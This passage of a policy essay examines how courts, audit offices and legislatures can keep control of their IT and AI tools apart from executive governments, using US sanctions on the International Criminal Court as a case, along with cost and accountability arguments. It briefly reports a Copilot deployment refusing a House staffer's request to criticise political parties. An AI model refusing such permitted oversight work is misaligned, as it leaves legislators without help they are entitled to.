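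The boundary of that branch is disputed, however. In May 2025 the president fired the Librarian of Congress and then the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the library. The second dismissal came a day after the office published a draft report on AI companies' use of copyrighted work. An appeals court let the office's head return that September while the case continued.

### The International Criminal Court

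The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. It depends on the United States, which isn't a member. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of American and Israeli personnel. By December the administration had also sanctioned two deputy prosecutors and eight judges. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* explains that anyone in the United States who provides technology to a sanctioned person risks a fine or up to 20 years in prison.

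By May 2025 Khan had reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court, according to JusticeInfo. But a Microsoft spokesperson also said the company was in contact with the court during the process that ended in the "disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both statements can be true if Khan lost his account but the court kept its service. It remains unclear who disconnected Khan and at whose request.

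In October 2025, the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The move covers about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Osvaldo Zavala Giler, the court's registrar, said it had to reduce its dependence even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term" (*Handelsblatt*, quoted in Brussels Signal, 2025).

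In September 2026 the Russian trade site CNews reported that the International Criminal Court (ICC) had decided to give up all systems from companies under US jurisdiction. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by 25 September. Moving to European suppliers did not remove the risk, because even a supplier outside US jurisdiction may need American banks, software or customers. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, dropped its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions (CNews).

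On 9 October the administration sanctioned the court itself. Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026) reported in November that the sanctions seriously hampered the court's daily work, partly by blocking Microsoft's services. But according to the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, as relayed by the Russian state news agency in Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the US Treasury issued a licence on the day of the sanctions, with no fixed term, that lets American IT companies keep serving the court. If that is right, the court can still use American technology, but only while the Treasury allows it.

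This case is about email and office software, but it also applies to AI because the sanctions prohibit providing any service to a sanctioned person or institution. A supplier would have to close an account for a hosted model just as it would close a mailbox. The prosecutor's office already uses AI to sort the evidence that witnesses and governments submit, and keeps evidence on American cloud software. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, raised the risk to both the AI use and the stored evidence in *Artificial Sanctions* (2025), within three weeks of the first sanctions. In a September 2026 interview, Thorne suggested that the US administration may see the court as "an institutional pilot" (Anderson (2026), *US sanctions*).

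AI would also be harder for the court to replace than a word processor. An investigator who needs a frontier model can choose from only a few companies, most of them American. A downloaded open-weight model would at least keep working after a ban, as long as the court owned the machines it ran on.

### Courts and audit offices with separate systems

Separate budgets and purchasing are fairly common among courts, legislatures and audit offices. Separate AI systems are rarer.

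| Body | What it controls | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | Approves its own AI tools and buys its own licences | Commercial models |
| US federal courts | Set their own purchasing rules; the president must pass their budget request to Congress unchanged | GSA, which provides their courthouses |
| GAO | Built its own AI system, Galileo | Congress for money, and commercial cloud services |
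| UK National Audit Office | Gets its budget through a parliamentary commission instead of the finance ministry | Commercial suppliers |
| Brazil's courts | A council within the judiciary runs Sinapses, a shared platform for their AI models | Commercial models for some tools |
| Courts of England and Wales | Judges write their own AI guidance | An agency of the Ministry of Justice, which runs court IT |
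| India's courts | A Supreme Court committee guides their digital projects | The IT ministry's computing centre, which builds their case software |

An oversight body that buys its own AI may still not control how it behaves. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which gave one staffer the response "I can't create content that criticizes or condemns political parties". This restriction suits the House poorly because its committees investigate politicians.

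The House also borrowed its standards from the executive. The Committee on House Administration (2024) required House offices and related bodies to follow the AI risk framework of NIST, part of the Commerce Department. In his 2025 AI plan, the president told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from that framework. A legislature can avoid inheriting such changes automatically by adopting a dated version of the framework and voting on any update.

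A legislature can also put pressure on its own oversight bodies. In 2025 a US House committee approved a bill that would have cut the Government Accountability Office's budget roughly in half, to about $415 million. The law that finally passed kept the budget level. A budget that covers several years would give an audit office time to finish an unwelcome investigation, and it should also pay for the AI system the office uses.

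### Hosting abroad and sharing between countries

Hosting data in another country protects it from the home government only if the host country's law keeps that government out. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, including its court files, in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 treaty the site has protections like those of an embassy, so Luxembourg's police can't enter without Estonia's permission. The arrangement protects the state against an invasion or a cyberattack, but it would do little for a court in conflict with ministers, because the Estonian government controls the site. An audit office that wanted a similar site would need a treaty, which its own government would have to negotiate.

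Several countries could jointly own an AI service for their courts or audit offices. This seems to be untried, though the United Nations has run a shared computing centre for its agencies since 1971. The service would be vulnerable if one member paid too much of the bill, so the members should cap each country's share. If ten countries pay equal shares and one leaves, the others each pay 11% more, but if the one that leaves was paying 40%, their bills rise by two-thirds. The members should also agree on spending in advance. The ICC's member states held its budget to "zero growth" for years, and a former registrar told JusticeInfo that this had harmed the court's IT security.

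### What separation costs

The in-house system described earlier, which serves 300 officials, costs about $1.1 million a year. Suppose ten oversight bodies with 30 officials each want the same independence. If each runs its own system half that size, with one server and two specialists, each pays about $560,000 a year, for a total of $5.6 million. If they share the full system, each pays about $112,000.

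Sharing is five times cheaper, but the outage at Oversight.gov shows the danger of relying on one shared service with one source of funding. The ten bodies could reduce that danger by paying a year in advance and placing the second server in a different building under a different body's control. Each body should keep its own logs and a copy of the model.

Falling behind the executive also weakens oversight. One person familiar with House operations told The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that if Congress doesn't keep pace with how the executive works, "then we're not performing effective oversight". An underfunded separate system could be worse for an audit office than a good shared one, particularly for routine work that no minister would want to influence.

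### Whether elected governments should choose the tools

The majority in *Slaughter* made a democratic argument that also applies to AI. If one elected person is responsible for how officials use power, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The justices added that commissions outside the president's control are still subject to politics because they tend to become more dependent on Congress. A supporter of executive control could argue that somebody has to decide how a public body's AI treats contested questions, and that voters can't remove an AI company's executives or an audit office's technology staff. Governments also know things about security threats that a small court doesn't.

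Accountability to voters is a good reason to let elected governments control the tools of bodies that carry out their policies, such as a tax office, but a weaker reason to let them control the tools of bodies that check them. Voters can blame a president for misspent money only if they find out about it, and the auditor who would tell them needs tools that the president can't switch off. Legislators could control those tools instead, since they are also elected and already set audit offices' budgets in many countries.

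The legislature could set general requirements for security, accuracy and record-keeping, and each oversight body could choose any model that meets them. A government that considered a model dangerous could show its evidence to a judge in private and ask for an order to remove the model. In an emergency the order could take effect the same day. Otherwise the body would finish its open cases before removing the model, so that a minister under investigation couldn't use a security warning to stop the investigation.
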